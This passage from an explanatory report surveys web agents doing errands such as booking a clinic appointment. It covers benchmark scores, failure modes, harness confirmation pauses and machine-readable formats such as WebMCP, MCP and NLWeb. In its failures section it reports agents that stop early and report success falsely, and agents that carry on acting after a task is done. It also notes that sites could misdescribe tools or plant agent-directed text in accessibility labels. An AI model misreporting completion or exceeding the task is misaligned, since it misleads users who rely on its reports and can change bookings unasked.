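| Online-Mind2Web | Handoff | 97.7% | Tasks finished on live sites, according to human judges |
| WebArena-Verified | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | Tasks finished on copied sites |
| WebArena-Pro | GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | Tasks finished on copied sites, with every criterion met |
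| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | Long tasks finished |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Points for partial progress |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | Points for partial progress |

Opus 4.8 earned more than half the points but finished a fifth of the tasks, so the last two rows do not show that agents now finish most of these long jobs. The newer scores also come from a subset of tasks that works without internet access.

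None of these figures measures the chance that an agent will complete an ordinary errand. Kerboua and colleagues discarded tasks that an agent solved on its first attempt, so their benchmark is harder than a random sample of web tasks. Online-Mind2Web excludes tasks blocked by CAPTCHAs, which makes it easier than the live Web. The best products can probably complete a short task easily on a popular site that allows agents. Their success is less certain for a booking that depends on an insurer's site, a clinic's site and a personal calendar.

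Medical administration is still difficult for agents, at least on one test that a Stanford laboratory built with Stanford Healthcare. Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists a top score of 51.9 per cent on that test, shared by Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The cost per task varies as widely as the success rate. Running GPT 6.1 Sol on the 300 tasks in WebArena-Pro cost $166, or about 55 cents each. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80 per cent on the company's own benchmark of live websites, at almost $6 a task. Few patients would pay that much to save twenty minutes booking an appointment, but a business might.

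### What goes wrong

Agents now fail more often because of bad planning than because they click in the wrong place. Dong and colleagues diagnosed 122 genuine failures and attributed 35 per cent to bad planning and 14 per cent to carrying out a reasonable plan badly, for example by choosing the wrong control. The most common single failure, at almost 30 per cent, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

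Long tasks give an agent more to remember. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. Agents generally handled individual actions well, but they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked. They also spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on fixing mistakes. A patient's agent could similarly find a convenient clinic but forget the half-hour travel limit.

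Pop-ups cause trouble because the page can change between the model's observation and the click. One OSWorld 2.0 booking task has a moving pop-up, so its position in the screenshot is out of date by the time the harness clicks. A cookie notice or newsletter offer usually stays in one place, but an agent that works from the accessibility tree may still try to click the form behind it.

Models also misread images. A model that misreads which day is highlighted on a calendar may book the wrong day, even if it reasons carefully. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people and found consistent weaknesses. The effect on computer tasks varies between models. On the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* that need visual and spatial precision, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9 per cent of the points, compared with about 49 per cent overall, while GPT-5.5 earned 51.2 per cent,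 slightly more than its overall score.

Benchmark scores barely reflect the difficulty of getting past login walls, though reaching the insurer's directory may be the hardest part of a patient's task. Kerboua and colleagues log the agent in before each task starts, and the designers of live benchmarks often remove sites that block agents. A CAPTCHA on a remaining site can make a task impossible. Dong and colleagues checked 23 failed runs from AssistantBench, a benchmark on the open Web, and found that five failed because the task was broken in this way or because a search engine no longer worked.

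An agent can also stop too early and report success, for example at a summary page that still needs a final "Confirm". In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 8 of the 122 failures came from stopping early and another 4 from a missing or mistaken check. These errors were much less common than useless repetition, but they can do more harm, because a patient who believes the report will not look for another appointment. Agents can also stop too late. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes continued for more than 50 steps after meeting all the task's requirements. On a booking site, extra clicks could change or duplicate the appointment.

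### Thirty steps in a row

A small error rate matters more as a task gets longer. If a task has 30 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent finishes the task with probability *p*³⁰. With *p* at 95 per cent, it finishes 21 per cent of such tasks. At 99 per cent it finishes 74 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 97 per cent. To finish nine tasks in ten, it would need to get about 99.65 per cent of its steps right.

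This calculation explains why an agent can look almost perfect in a short demonstration and still fail often at longer tasks. But it predicts the performance of real agents poorly because several of its assumptions are false.

An agent can often undo a mistake, such as by going back after opening the wrong clinic's page. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) measured two agents on WebArena. In the tasks they completed, 89 per cent of one agent's steps and 63 per cent of the other's succeeded. The formula counts a task as failed if any step fails, so it underestimates how well these agents do.

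Websites also differ in difficulty. An agent that got 99.9 per cent of steps right on half of all sites and 90 per cent on the other half would average just under 95 per cent. From that average, the formula predicts that it would finish 21 per cent of its 30-step tasks, but it would finish about half, with 97 per cent on the easy sites and 4 per cent on the hard ones.

In the OSWorld 2.0 results, successes cluster strongly within tasks. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8 per cent of the points. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would have completed fewer than one task in ten million, but it completed one in five. The comparison is rough because some checkpoints carry more weight than others, but the gap is far too large for unequal weights to explain.

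Dependence between steps can also make matters worse. If an agent chooses "Follow-up" by mistake, it can fill in every later field correctly and still make the wrong booking. Retrying also helps less than it would if failures were independent. Two independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure, would both fail only 1 per cent of the time. But if the first attempt fails because the model cannot read a date picker, the second will probably fail too.

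An agent that completes a task once may fail at it the next time. Someone who lets an agent book every appointment needs it to succeed consistently, which a single success rate doesn't measure. Kerboua and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would strengthen conclusions about reliability.

### What people can use

People can already give such tasks to several products besides the agent features in Chrome and Edge. Perplexity announced its Comet browser in July 2025, with an assistant that can do research and sort through email. OpenAI followed in October with ChatGPT Atlas, whose optional Agent Mode can plan a trip or shop using the user's open tabs. Anthropic offers Claude for Chrome, an extension that works in existing browser sessions.

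OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra brought faster computer use to ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product. The model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. Paying ChatGPT users can use it, but an administrator has to switch it on for Enterprise accounts. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

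Astra can fill in routine gaps by itself. In Codex, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but OpenAI says Astra waits for the user before consequential decisions. Safety checks can also pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex so the user can review the next action.

A harness can make the agent pause before some actions without relying on the model's judgement. Vardanyan describes one that blocks clicks on anything labelled "refund" or "delete" until the user confirms. This works when the agent picks an element from the accessibility tree, because the harness can read the label. It is much harder when the agent gives only a position on a screenshot. On the clinic's form, the same rule could cover the "Confirm" button, so that the patient sees the 40-euro cancellation fee before agreeing to it.

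## What can a website publish for agents?

A pause before "Confirm" protects the patient, but the agent still has to work through the clinic's form to reach that button. The clinic could make this easier by publishing something designed for programs. It could describe itself more fully, answer agents' questions, offer functions that agents can call, or run its own agent.

| Format | Who proposed it | What the clinic has to build | What the agent receives |
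|---|---|---|---|
| JSON-LD with schema.org | Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, who launched the vocabulary in 2011 | Labels inside its existing pages | Facts such as opening hours and prices |
| llms.txt | Jeremy Howard of the research company Answer.AI, September 2024 | One text file at a fixed address | A summary of the site and a list of useful links |
| NLWeb | Microsoft, May 2025 | A question-answering service over its own data | Matching items, as schema.org data |
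| MCP server | Anthropic, November 2024 | A separate service with its own login | A list of functions, and the result of each call |
| A2A agent card | Google, April 2025 | An agent of its own, and a file that describes it | The address and skills of an agent it can deal with |
| WebMCP | Engineers at Microsoft and Google, August 2025 | Script or form attributes in its existing pages | Functions that work while the page is open |

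### Facts and links

Many clinics already publish JSON-LD for search engines, and an agent that reads the page's HTML can take the opening hours from that data without interpreting the layout. Agents that work only from the accessibility tree or a screenshot will miss the JSON-LD because the browser never displays it.

A website can publish much more for agents than its opening hours. For *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of an online shop with the same products and prices. The ordinary version kept its product data inside JavaScript. The "agent-ready" version also published the data as JSON-LD and in separate files, attached product identifiers and stock levels to its buttons, and added date fields so that an agent could judge whether information was current.

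None of this gives an agent a function for booking. Schema.org has had a vocabulary for actions, including reservations, since 2014, but most site owners had little reason to use it.

An llms.txt file is even simpler than JSON-LD. It is written in Markdown, which is plain text with marks for headings and links. The clinic's file would start with the clinic's name and perhaps a one-sentence summary, then link to the pages on insurance, prices and cancellations, with a short note on each. Howard also suggested publishing a plain-text copy of each useful page, so that a model would not have to process menus and layout code.

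An llms.txt file takes minutes to write, but few AI services may read it. In April 2025 John Mueller of Google's search team compared it to the keywords tag, a hidden list of search terms that search engines came to ignore because site owners could put anything in it. He said that no AI service he knew of had announced it was using llms.txt, and that site owners' server logs showed the services did not even request it. Later that year the marketing-software company SE Ranking examined about 300,000 domains. It found the file on roughly one in ten, and found no sign that AI-generated answers cited those sites more often.

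Software documentation is a better case for llms.txt. Anthropic and other companies publish the file for their developer manuals, and a programmer can point a coding assistant at it. A browser agent that a patient sends to a booking page has no particular reason to look for it. A clinic can check its server logs for agents requesting machine-readable content, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Designing Websites for People and AI Agents with WebMCP* recommends web teams do before deciding what to build.

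### Questions, functions and other agents

NLWeb has close ties to the Semantic Web, as its creator, R. V. Guha, had earlier helped create RDF and schema.org. To use it, the clinic loads its schema.org data into a database that supports search by meaning, and connects a language model. An agent can then send a question in plain language, such as "Which of your physiotherapists work on Thursday evenings?" The service finds likely items, the model ranks them, and the agent receives a list of schema.org objects with names, links and descriptions. In this basic mode the results come from the clinic's own data, so the model should not invent a therapist, though it may rank one too low.

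Microsoft's first partners for NLWeb included Tripadvisor, Eventbrite and O'Reilly Media, which have large collections to search. A clinic with four therapists would gain much less from it. NLWeb's core is a single function called "ask", so an agent would still need another way to book an appointment.

Each NLWeb service is also an MCP server. Anthropic introduced MCP so that developers could connect a service to many AI applications without writing a new connector for each one. An agent's software connects to the server and requests its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema, which formally lists the values the tool accepts. The model chooses a tool and fills in the values, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in the spring of 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the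 new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, and counted more than 10,000 active public servers.

A clinic's MCP server could make a booking with no page open, for instance when a cancellation at night frees a time. But the clinic would have to rebuild much of what its website already does. The server does not receive the patient's browser cookies, so it needs its own way for the patient to log in and authorise the agent. It also does not receive what the patient has entered in the form, so if the patient has already chosen Thursday and typed in a policy number, the agent has to send both again.

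A2A (Agent2Agent) suits errands that need some back and forth. The clinic publishes an agent card, a file that lists its agent's skills, network address and accepted login methods. The patient's agent reads the card and sends a message. The clinic's agent can answer at once, or open a task and ask for more information before booking, such as whether the knee problem is new. FIPA's agents exchanged similar requests and proposals in the 1990s, but A2A does not try to define what either agent believes, and the two can write to each other in ordinary language.

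Google launched A2A with more than fifty partners, many of them sellers of business software, and handed it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. A2A is the most demanding option for a small business because someone has to build and supervise the clinic's agent.

### How WebMCP works

WebMCP puts the functions in the page itself. Walderman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *WebMCP*, proposed that pages offer functions they already have as tools for agents and assistive technologies. Suppose the clinic's developer adds this script to the booking page:

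```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "book-appointment",
  description: "Book a free time with a physiotherapist. " +
               "A late cancellation costs 40 euros.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      visitType:    { type: "string",
                      enum: ["initial assessment", "follow-up"] },
      start:        { type: "string", format: "date-time" },
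      policyNumber: { type: "string" }
    },
    required: ["visitType", "start", "policyNumber"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false },
  execute: async (input) => {
    const booking = await submitBooking(input);
    showConfirmation(booking);
    return { confirmation: booking.number };
  }
});
```

The script registers a tool with a name, a description for the model to read, a schema for the inputs, and a function to run. The function calls `submitBooking`, the same code that runs when a patient presses "Confirm". Setting `readOnlyHint` to false signals that the tool changes something, which helps an agent decide when to ask permission.

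When the patient's agent opens the page, it asks the browser which tools are available and receives the name, description and schema. The model decides that the tool fits the request and returns a call:

```
{
  "tool": "book-appointment",
  "arguments": {
    "visitType": "initial assessment",
    "start": "2026-12-10T17:40:00+01:00",
    "policyNumber": "PN-204816"
  }
}
```

The browser passes these values to the page and runs the function there. The function has the same access as the rest of the page's code, including the patient's login, so the clinic needs no second login system. The clinic's server makes its usual checks, the page shows the confirmation, and the agent receives the confirmation number. The agent doesn't have to find a menu, wait for the times to redraw or work out which button is for 17:40.

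This is much less formal than the OWL-S description of the same service, since only the inputs have a schema. An English description states that the time must be available and that the fee is 40 euros, and the agent's model has to interpret it. The developer doesn't need an ontology, but a reasoner can't check the description.

The developer can also turn an existing form into a tool by adding attributes to its HTML. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration with an appointment widget, does this with a tool name, a description and a short note on each field. The browser builds the input schema from the form's controls. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, the agent only fills in the form and the person presses the button, unless the developer adds `toolautosubmit`. This default would give the clinic a confirmation step without relying on the agent's harness for one.

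WebMCP cannot replace an MCP server for every purpose. Chrome for Developers (2026) lists its main limits. A tool works only while its page is open, and an agent has to visit a site to learn whether it has any tools, so the patient's agent would still have to find the clinic some other way. Sites with complicated interfaces may also need extra JavaScript to keep the page and the tools in sync.

A tool can work correctly without giving the agent all the information it needs. InfoQ (2026) reports that early adopters found agents needed accurate details of policies, eligibility and exceptions. For example, the clinic's tool would not show whether the patient's insurer covers the treatment. The recommended limits are 500 characters for a tool's description and 1,500 for its output, so the clinic can't just paste in all its terms.

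### A draft in live use

*WebMCP* is a draft specification from the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group. It is not a web standard and carries a notice that it is not on the W3C's standards track.

Browsers have begun to support WebMCP. Google's Chrome team released an early preview on 10 February 2026 and later started an origin trial, which lets a site turn on an unfinished browser feature for its visitors for a limited time. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists Chrome 156 as the trial's last version. Edge has a trial too. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP*, dated 2 December 2026, still describes the interface as experimental and available for testing in Edge 159 or later.

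ChatGPT's built-in browser also supports WebMCP. OpenAI has merged Atlas, formerly a separate product, into ChatGPT. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* also lists experimental support in the Brave browser's assistant as of 5 November.

Sites that adopted WebMCP early had to keep up with its changes. Nabors recounts that the group dropped two functions in March, a few weeks later replaced the function for removing a tool, and also moved the whole interface from the browser's `navigator` object to its `document` object. A clinic that had copied an example from the February preview would have had to rewrite it.

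Some large companies accepted that risk. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported on 28 August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products. OpenAI's Runme, a notebook that runs in the browser, has tools for reading instructions and updating the notebook. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has put tools on many of its storefronts. Agents can use them to search the catalogue, show a particular size or colour, manage orders and look up the shop's policies.

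In September OpenAI led a campaign to involve more developers through a competition called the WebMCP Challenge. Its partners were Google Chrome, Shopify, Cloudflare, and the hosting companies Netlify, Vercel and Render. Nabors observes that Google and OpenAI have the most to gain if the Web becomes easy for agents to use, since both want people to reach it through their assistants. Nabors still recommends that sites whose visitors use such assistants try WebMCP on one important task and watch the results for three to six months.

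The best public figure on adoption comes from W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the record of a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which examines how proposals would affect the Web as a whole. Dominic Farolino of Google told the TAG in August that developers in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times. But every page registers its tools again when it loads, whether or not an agent is present, so the figure does not show how many sites take part or how often agents call the tools. A shopping platform with six tools on each page would reach 172 million registrations after about 29 million page views.

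Other browser makers may keep WebMCP from becoming universal. The developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, formally opposed it on 11 June 2026 (Osman, 2026, *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had not settled its position by early November, though Google was changing the interface to try to win its support. On its browser-support page *document.modelContext*, Web Platform DX rates the feature as very unlikely to reach all the major browsers in its current form.

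The W3C may soon form an Agentic Web Working Group, which, unlike a community group, could produce official standards. De Vries (2026), in *Reflections from TPAC 2026*, reports that broad consensus to form the group emerged at the W3C's annual meeting in October. On 17 November, Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, still described its charter as a proposal.

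### Should the Web adapt to agents?

In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025), Xing Han Lù and three colleagues argued that agents struggle because they have to use interfaces made for people. They proposed an "Agentic Web Interface" designed for agents from the start. They said it should be standardised, safe, cheap to host and easy for developers to adopt. It should also give agents information in a form that suits them and keep people in control. The position paper gives principles and leaves the detailed design to others.

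WebKit's developers would rather improve the pages that people already use. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes their view that if an agent finds a site's actions hard to use, the gap lies in "the page's own semantics". They want to close that gap in HTML and ARIA, a set of attributes that label controls for screen readers. A clearly labelled date picker would help a blind patient as well as an agent. De Vries, in *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, quotes a further objection that WebMCP won't be as reliable as its supporters promise, because agents still have to choose and interpret tools from natural-language descriptions.

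Farolino's best reply is that Apple's own Siri operates Mac applications only through functions that their developers declare, much as a page does with WebMCP. Mac applications are known for being accessible, and the tools for building them encourage clear labels. If good labels were enough, Apple would hardly need the functions. This is strong evidence that declared functions are useful, though it does not settle whether web pages should declare them in JavaScript or in HTML.

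Yoav Weiss, who works on Shopify's tools, doubts that HTML could cover them all. A standards body might define an "add to cart" button, but Shopify already has more tools than that and is still adding them, and other kinds of site need quite different functions. Idan Levin, whose company publishes a WebMCP benchmark, argued to the TAG that if HTML became rich enough to describe every action's inputs, outputs and side effects, it would amount to a second version of WebMCP.

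A site could also do nothing and wait for better agents. Marcos Cáceres, a member of the TAG, remarked during the review that some user agents already do similar things without giving developers extra work. Agents are improving quickly. The consultancy Merj began testing them on websites in November 2025, and Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, warns that a scenario that failed in December may pass today. A clinic that builds tools because a model struggles with date pickers may find that the next model handles date pickers well. But even a flawless browser agent has to read, click and wait at every step, so tools could remain faster and cheaper.

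### When the tool and the page disagree

Suppose the clinic raises its late-cancellation fee to 60 euros. Someone updates the booking page but forgets the tool's description, so agents keep telling patients that the fee is 40 euros. Someone would probably complain about a wrong figure on the page within days, but the one in the tool's description could stay there for months because nobody at the clinic sees it, a weakness that hidden metadata also had in 2001.

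Sharing code prevents part of the problem. The clinic's tool runs the same function as the "Confirm" button, so a change to the booking process affects both, but the tool's description has to be updated separately. A tool made from an HTML form shares more with the page because its fields come from the form that patients fill in, but its description can also go out of date.

Some members of the TAG therefore want the group to finish the HTML version before browsers ship the JavaScript one. Google replies that developers have shown they prefer JavaScript. Farolino put registrations of HTML tools at about 20,000, against the 172 million in JavaScript, although the minutes of a meeting a few days earlier record a couple of million for HTML. Cáceres gave the JavaScript version's popularity little weight, since JavaScript developers will use a JavaScript interface if given one. Farolino argues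 more persuasively that many tasks, such as adding a layer in a picture editor, don't resemble filling in a form. Booking an appointment does, so HTML could be enough for the clinic.

On 26 October the W3C TAG published interim comments on WebMCP. It accepted that agents can be slow, brittle and expensive on ordinary pages and that WebMCP addresses this. Its main worry was an "agent-only description" of what a page can do, which people and their screen readers couldn't access. Sites might eventually offer some functions only to agents, and users would have to ask an agent what those functions were. Members had also seen an example that put limits on the permitted values in text for the model instead of in the HTML, where they belonged. On the clinic's site, an agent might then be told that patients can book at most 60 days ahead, while the form let a person choose any date.

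Putting everything in the accessibility layer is also risky. Matthew Atkinson told the TAG that developers were already filling ARIA attributes with text meant for agents. A blind patient's screen reader could then read out instructions for a program instead of a button's name. Flanagan thinks commercial interest in agents could either help or harm accessibility. *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the W3C's strategy team wants developers to leave ARIA alone.

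Google requires schema.org markup to match the visible page, but WebMCP has no equivalent rule yet. According to its draft specification, nothing guarantees that a tool will do what its description says, so a dishonest site could also misdescribe its tools on purpose.

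## Do machine-readable interfaces make agents better?

If the clinic maintains a booking tool as well as a booking page, it takes on extra work and the risk that the two won't match. The tool is worth maintaining only if agents book more reliably, faster or more cheaply with it. Few experiments have compared the same tasks with and without machine-readable interfaces, and the most detailed one used online shops.

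### Scoring a list that is partly right

Many of these tasks ask for a list. Suppose four clinics meet the patient's conditions, and the agent returns five clinics, of which three are right. Precision is the share of the returned items that are correct, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the correct items that the agent found, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67

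F1 is closer to the lower of the two figures, so an agent can't get a high score by listing every clinic in the city. A stricter measure, the completion rate, gives 1 for exactly the right list and 0 for anything else, so the agent in this example would get 0.

### Four ways into the same shops

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated shops with 4,421 real product offers. They set 91 tasks, from finding every offer for a particular processor to completing a purchase, and built or borrowed an agent for each of four interfaces:

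- The HTML agent read each page's accessibility tree, clicked, typed, and used the shops' own search boxes.
- The RAG agent (for retrieval-augmented generation) never visited the shops. It searched an index of their pages, which a crawler had reduced to plain text. To buy something, it called functions that the researchers had written.
- The MCP agent called each shop's own functions, which had different names and returned results in different formats.
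- The NLWeb agent sent each shop questions in plain language and received schema.org data. It used MCP tools for the cart and checkout.

Each agent ran with four models from 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives averages over the four.

| Measure | HTML | RAG | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all tasks | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Completion rate | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
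| Tokens per task | 241,000 | 47,000 | 140,000 | 71,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.52 | $0.10 | $0.27 | $0.10 |
| Time per task | 291 s | 50 s | 62 s | 53 s |
| F1, specific products | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| F1, vague requests | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| F1, cheapest offer | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| F1, cart and checkout | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The other agents were about five times as fast as the HTML agent and used roughly a third as many tokens. The HTML agent was slower mostly because it needed 23 steps for an average task.

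Their advantage in accuracy came mainly from specific requests and checkout. On vague requests, such as finding a compact keyboard that suits remote work on a laptop, the HTML agent beat both the RAG and MCP agents. The other three agents' errors suggest that a better interface helped so little there because cleaner data does not correct failures of judgement. Most of the wrong products were near misses, such as a kit of memory sticks instead of a single stick. Agents sometimes read "more than" as "equal to", and the NLWeb agent often received the right product but didn't choose it.

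The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. With GPT-5, the HTML agent scored 0.78 on vague requests, ahead of NLWeb at 0.72 and MCP at 0.65. When the three kinds of search are weighted by their number of tasks, GPT-5 scored about 0.78 through both HTML and MCP, 0.81 through NLWeb and 0.85 through RAG.

GPT-5 had much more trouble with checkout, where it scored 0.64 through HTML and 0.98 through each of the other interfaces. The older GPT-4.1 got a perfect score on the same HTML tasks but only 0.86 through MCP. The forms were therefore usable, and GPT-5's difficulty probably had more to do with how it worked with that agent software.

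NLWeb's shared vocabulary made little difference to accuracy. Its F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.75 for MCP, so the models handled four shops with four different product formats well. NLWeb halved the number of tokens, but the reduction depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 used about 46,000 tokens per task with NLWeb and 232,000 with MCP, while GPT-4.1 used nearly the same number with both. The vocabulary may not account for all of the reduction, since NLWeb also gave every shop the same search function.

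### How much of the gain came from better search?

The HTML agent had to use the shops' ordinary search boxes. The other three agents used a search engine based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so they could find a suitable product even if its description used different words. Steiner and colleagues didn't test an HTML agent with this better search, so it's unclear how much of the ten-point gain in F1 came from the interface.

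The agents' software also differed. The HTML agent came from an earlier benchmark, while the researchers designed the others to assess their own results and refine their searches. None of the agents used prompt caching, which model providers offer as a discount on text they have recently processed. Caching would probably have reduced the HTML agent's costs the most, because that agent called the model so many times.

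The RAG agent's success is the best evidence that search mattered. The shops had published nothing for it, and the crawler had removed the pages' markup, yet the agent had the highest F1 and used the fewest tokens. One advantage was that it could search a single index of all four shops, while the MCP and NLWeb agents had to query each shop separately.

For finding information, a good index of ordinary pages did at least as well as interfaces that each shop had to build. To buy anything, though, the RAG agent still needed someone to write functions for the cart and checkout. An index also goes out of date, which matters more for appointment availability than for a keyboard's dimensions.

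Steiner and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons that also favour alternatives to browsing. In one, agents that called APIs had a 15 per cent higher success rate on WebArena than agents that browsed, when good APIs were available. In the other, RAG improved F1 by ten points on live shopping sites.

### Structured data inside the page

The clinic's simplest option is to add JSON-LD to its existing pages. Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*, tested whether this leads to better answers. They wrote 349 questions about pages from a blog, a legal-funding company, a tourism site for the Salzburg region and an outdoor-gear shop. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions, and a newer Gemini model graded each answer from 1 to 5.

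Each page had three versions: plain HTML, HTML with JSON-LD, and a redesigned page. The redesigned version put the structured data into readable text and added instructions for agents and visible links to related items. In the simpler of the two setups, the model answered after a single search. In the other, an agent could search again and follow links.

| Version of the page | Single search | Agent that can follow links |
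|---|---|---|
| Plain HTML | 3.62 | 4.36 |
| HTML with JSON-LD | 3.89 | 4.40 |
| Redesigned page | 4.69 | 4.70 |

A seventh condition gave the agent an even richer redesign. It scored 4.85, which was not a statistically significant improvement over 4.70.

JSON-LD by itself helped only a little. Volpini and colleagues report a gain of 0.17 for the single search, but the two averages differ by 0.27. Their results for each of the four sites, weighted by the number of questions, also give a gain of nearly 0.28. Almost all of the gain came from the legal site, where the score rose from 3.36 to 4.20. Scores fell slightly on the blog and in the shop.

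The experiment may understate what JSON-LD can do. The search software indexed only about the first 20,000 characters of each page, and the JSON-LD typically began around character 18,500, so the software often cut off some or all of it. Google's search engine avoids this problem by extracting JSON-LD separately. The agent that read plain HTML could also reach the structured data, because its tools let it look up the linked records. The 4.36 and 4.40 results therefore compare two ways of reaching much the same facts.

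The redesigned pages helped most where the original pages lacked information. On the tourism site, cuisine and opening hours were stored mainly in linked records, and the plain page showed only the records' addresses. Writing those facts out raised the single-search score from 2.19 to 4.92. The shop's pages already displayed prices and specifications, and its score barely changed, from 4.92 to 4.91. If the clinic already lists its hours and prices in plain text, it can expect little improvement.

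These results warrant some caution. All four authors work at WordLift, a company that sells pages of this kind. The reference answers also came from the same structured data that the redesigned pages displayed, so a page could score well simply because its wording resembled those answers. Volpini and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and recommend that human graders check the results against independently sourced answers.

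### Converting the page for the agent

All of these methods except RAG over plain pages require work by the site's operator. WEB$HELL, which Kim and colleagues presented in October 2026, does the conversion on the agent's side instead.

Agents built for research and agents built for operating websites each do badly at the other's work. Giving one agent both cleaned-up text and a browser solved this problem. On a sample of 100 WebArena-Verified tasks, the combined agent finished 74.0 per cent, compared with an average of 54.7 per cent for browser agents. But it sent the model about 74,000 tokens per call instead of 10,000, partly because it kept reading the same page in both forms to check one against the other.

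WEB$HELL gives the agent a single version of the page. A compiler goes through the HTML and turns each piece of information and each control into an object with an address, a value, and associations that explain its context. The clinic's menu for the type of visit might become:

```
address:      A0003
value:        select "Initial assessment" or "Follow-up"
association:  labelled "Type of visit", in the form "Book an appointment"
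```

The compiler uses fixed rules and no language model. An HTML `<select>` element becomes a choice, its `<option>` elements supply the possible answers, and the `<label>` supplies the purpose. A table cell keeps its row and column headings. If the cell is clickable, it also keeps the address of the action, so an agent that finds "17:40" can immediately see how to select it. The compiler also extracts any structured data embedded in the page.

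Compiling a page takes between half a second and three seconds on average. The software stores the result, so the agent can search it for a word or return to it later without loading the page again. After each action, the software compiles the new page and shows the agent what changed.

Kim and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, against three other ways of giving an agent access to the Web.

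| Benchmark | Kind of task | WEB$HELL | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | Filling in tables from many sites | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| SealQA | Questions with conflicting search results | 72.0 | 66.5 |
| WebArena-Verified | Operating copied websites | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| WebWalkerQA | Finding answers within one site | 67.1 | 63.6 |
| DeepResearchBench | Writing research reports | 53.4 | 52.8 |
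| DeepWeb-Bench | Calculations from many sources | 31.1 | 28.4 |

WEB$HELL had the highest score on every benchmark, and its cost per task was similar to or slightly below that of the cheapest alternative. Its lead on WebArena-Verified may be overstated, because the three alternatives did not include the combination of text and browser that had reached 74.0 per cent on the smaller sample. Kim and colleagues instead used a version with added file storage, which they had already found to be worse at operating websites.

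They also removed the references that connect information to actions, and success fell on both benchmarks that involve navigating websites. The agent that combined text, a browser and file storage also lacked these connections. In a news archive, it saw the search form as an unlabelled box and button, so it kept pressing "load more" until it ran out of steps. The WEB$HELL agent received the same form with its label attached and used it to find the article.

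These results weaken the case for asking every site to build something for agents. One team can improve a compiler and make millions of sites easier for agents to use, without any work by the sites' owners. But a compiler can only work with what the page contains. If the clinic's calendar consists of unlabelled boxes that differ only in colour, no rule can determine which ones are free. WEB$HELL's success therefore also supports the WebKit developers' argument that sites should improve their ordinary HTML. It doesn't show that compiled pages work as well as declared functions, because the comparison did not include WebMCP or NLWeb.

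Simpler ways of shortening the model's input tend to reduce accuracy somewhat. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) describes a program that shortens pages before they reach the model. On one benchmark it made each step 2.2 times as fast but kept only 84 per cent of the original success rate. OdoBot, the agent in *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026), never sends the model a full page. It completed 76.4 per cent of 45 tasks in Canvas, an online learning system, with about 20,000 tokens per task. A competing agent succeeded more often but used 77 per cent more tokens.

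### Measurements of WebMCP

Most claims about WebMCP's benefits include no figures. Chrome for Developers promises higher accuracy, and AI Engineer notes that a talk on WebMCP reported better performance and reliability but gave no benchmark results.

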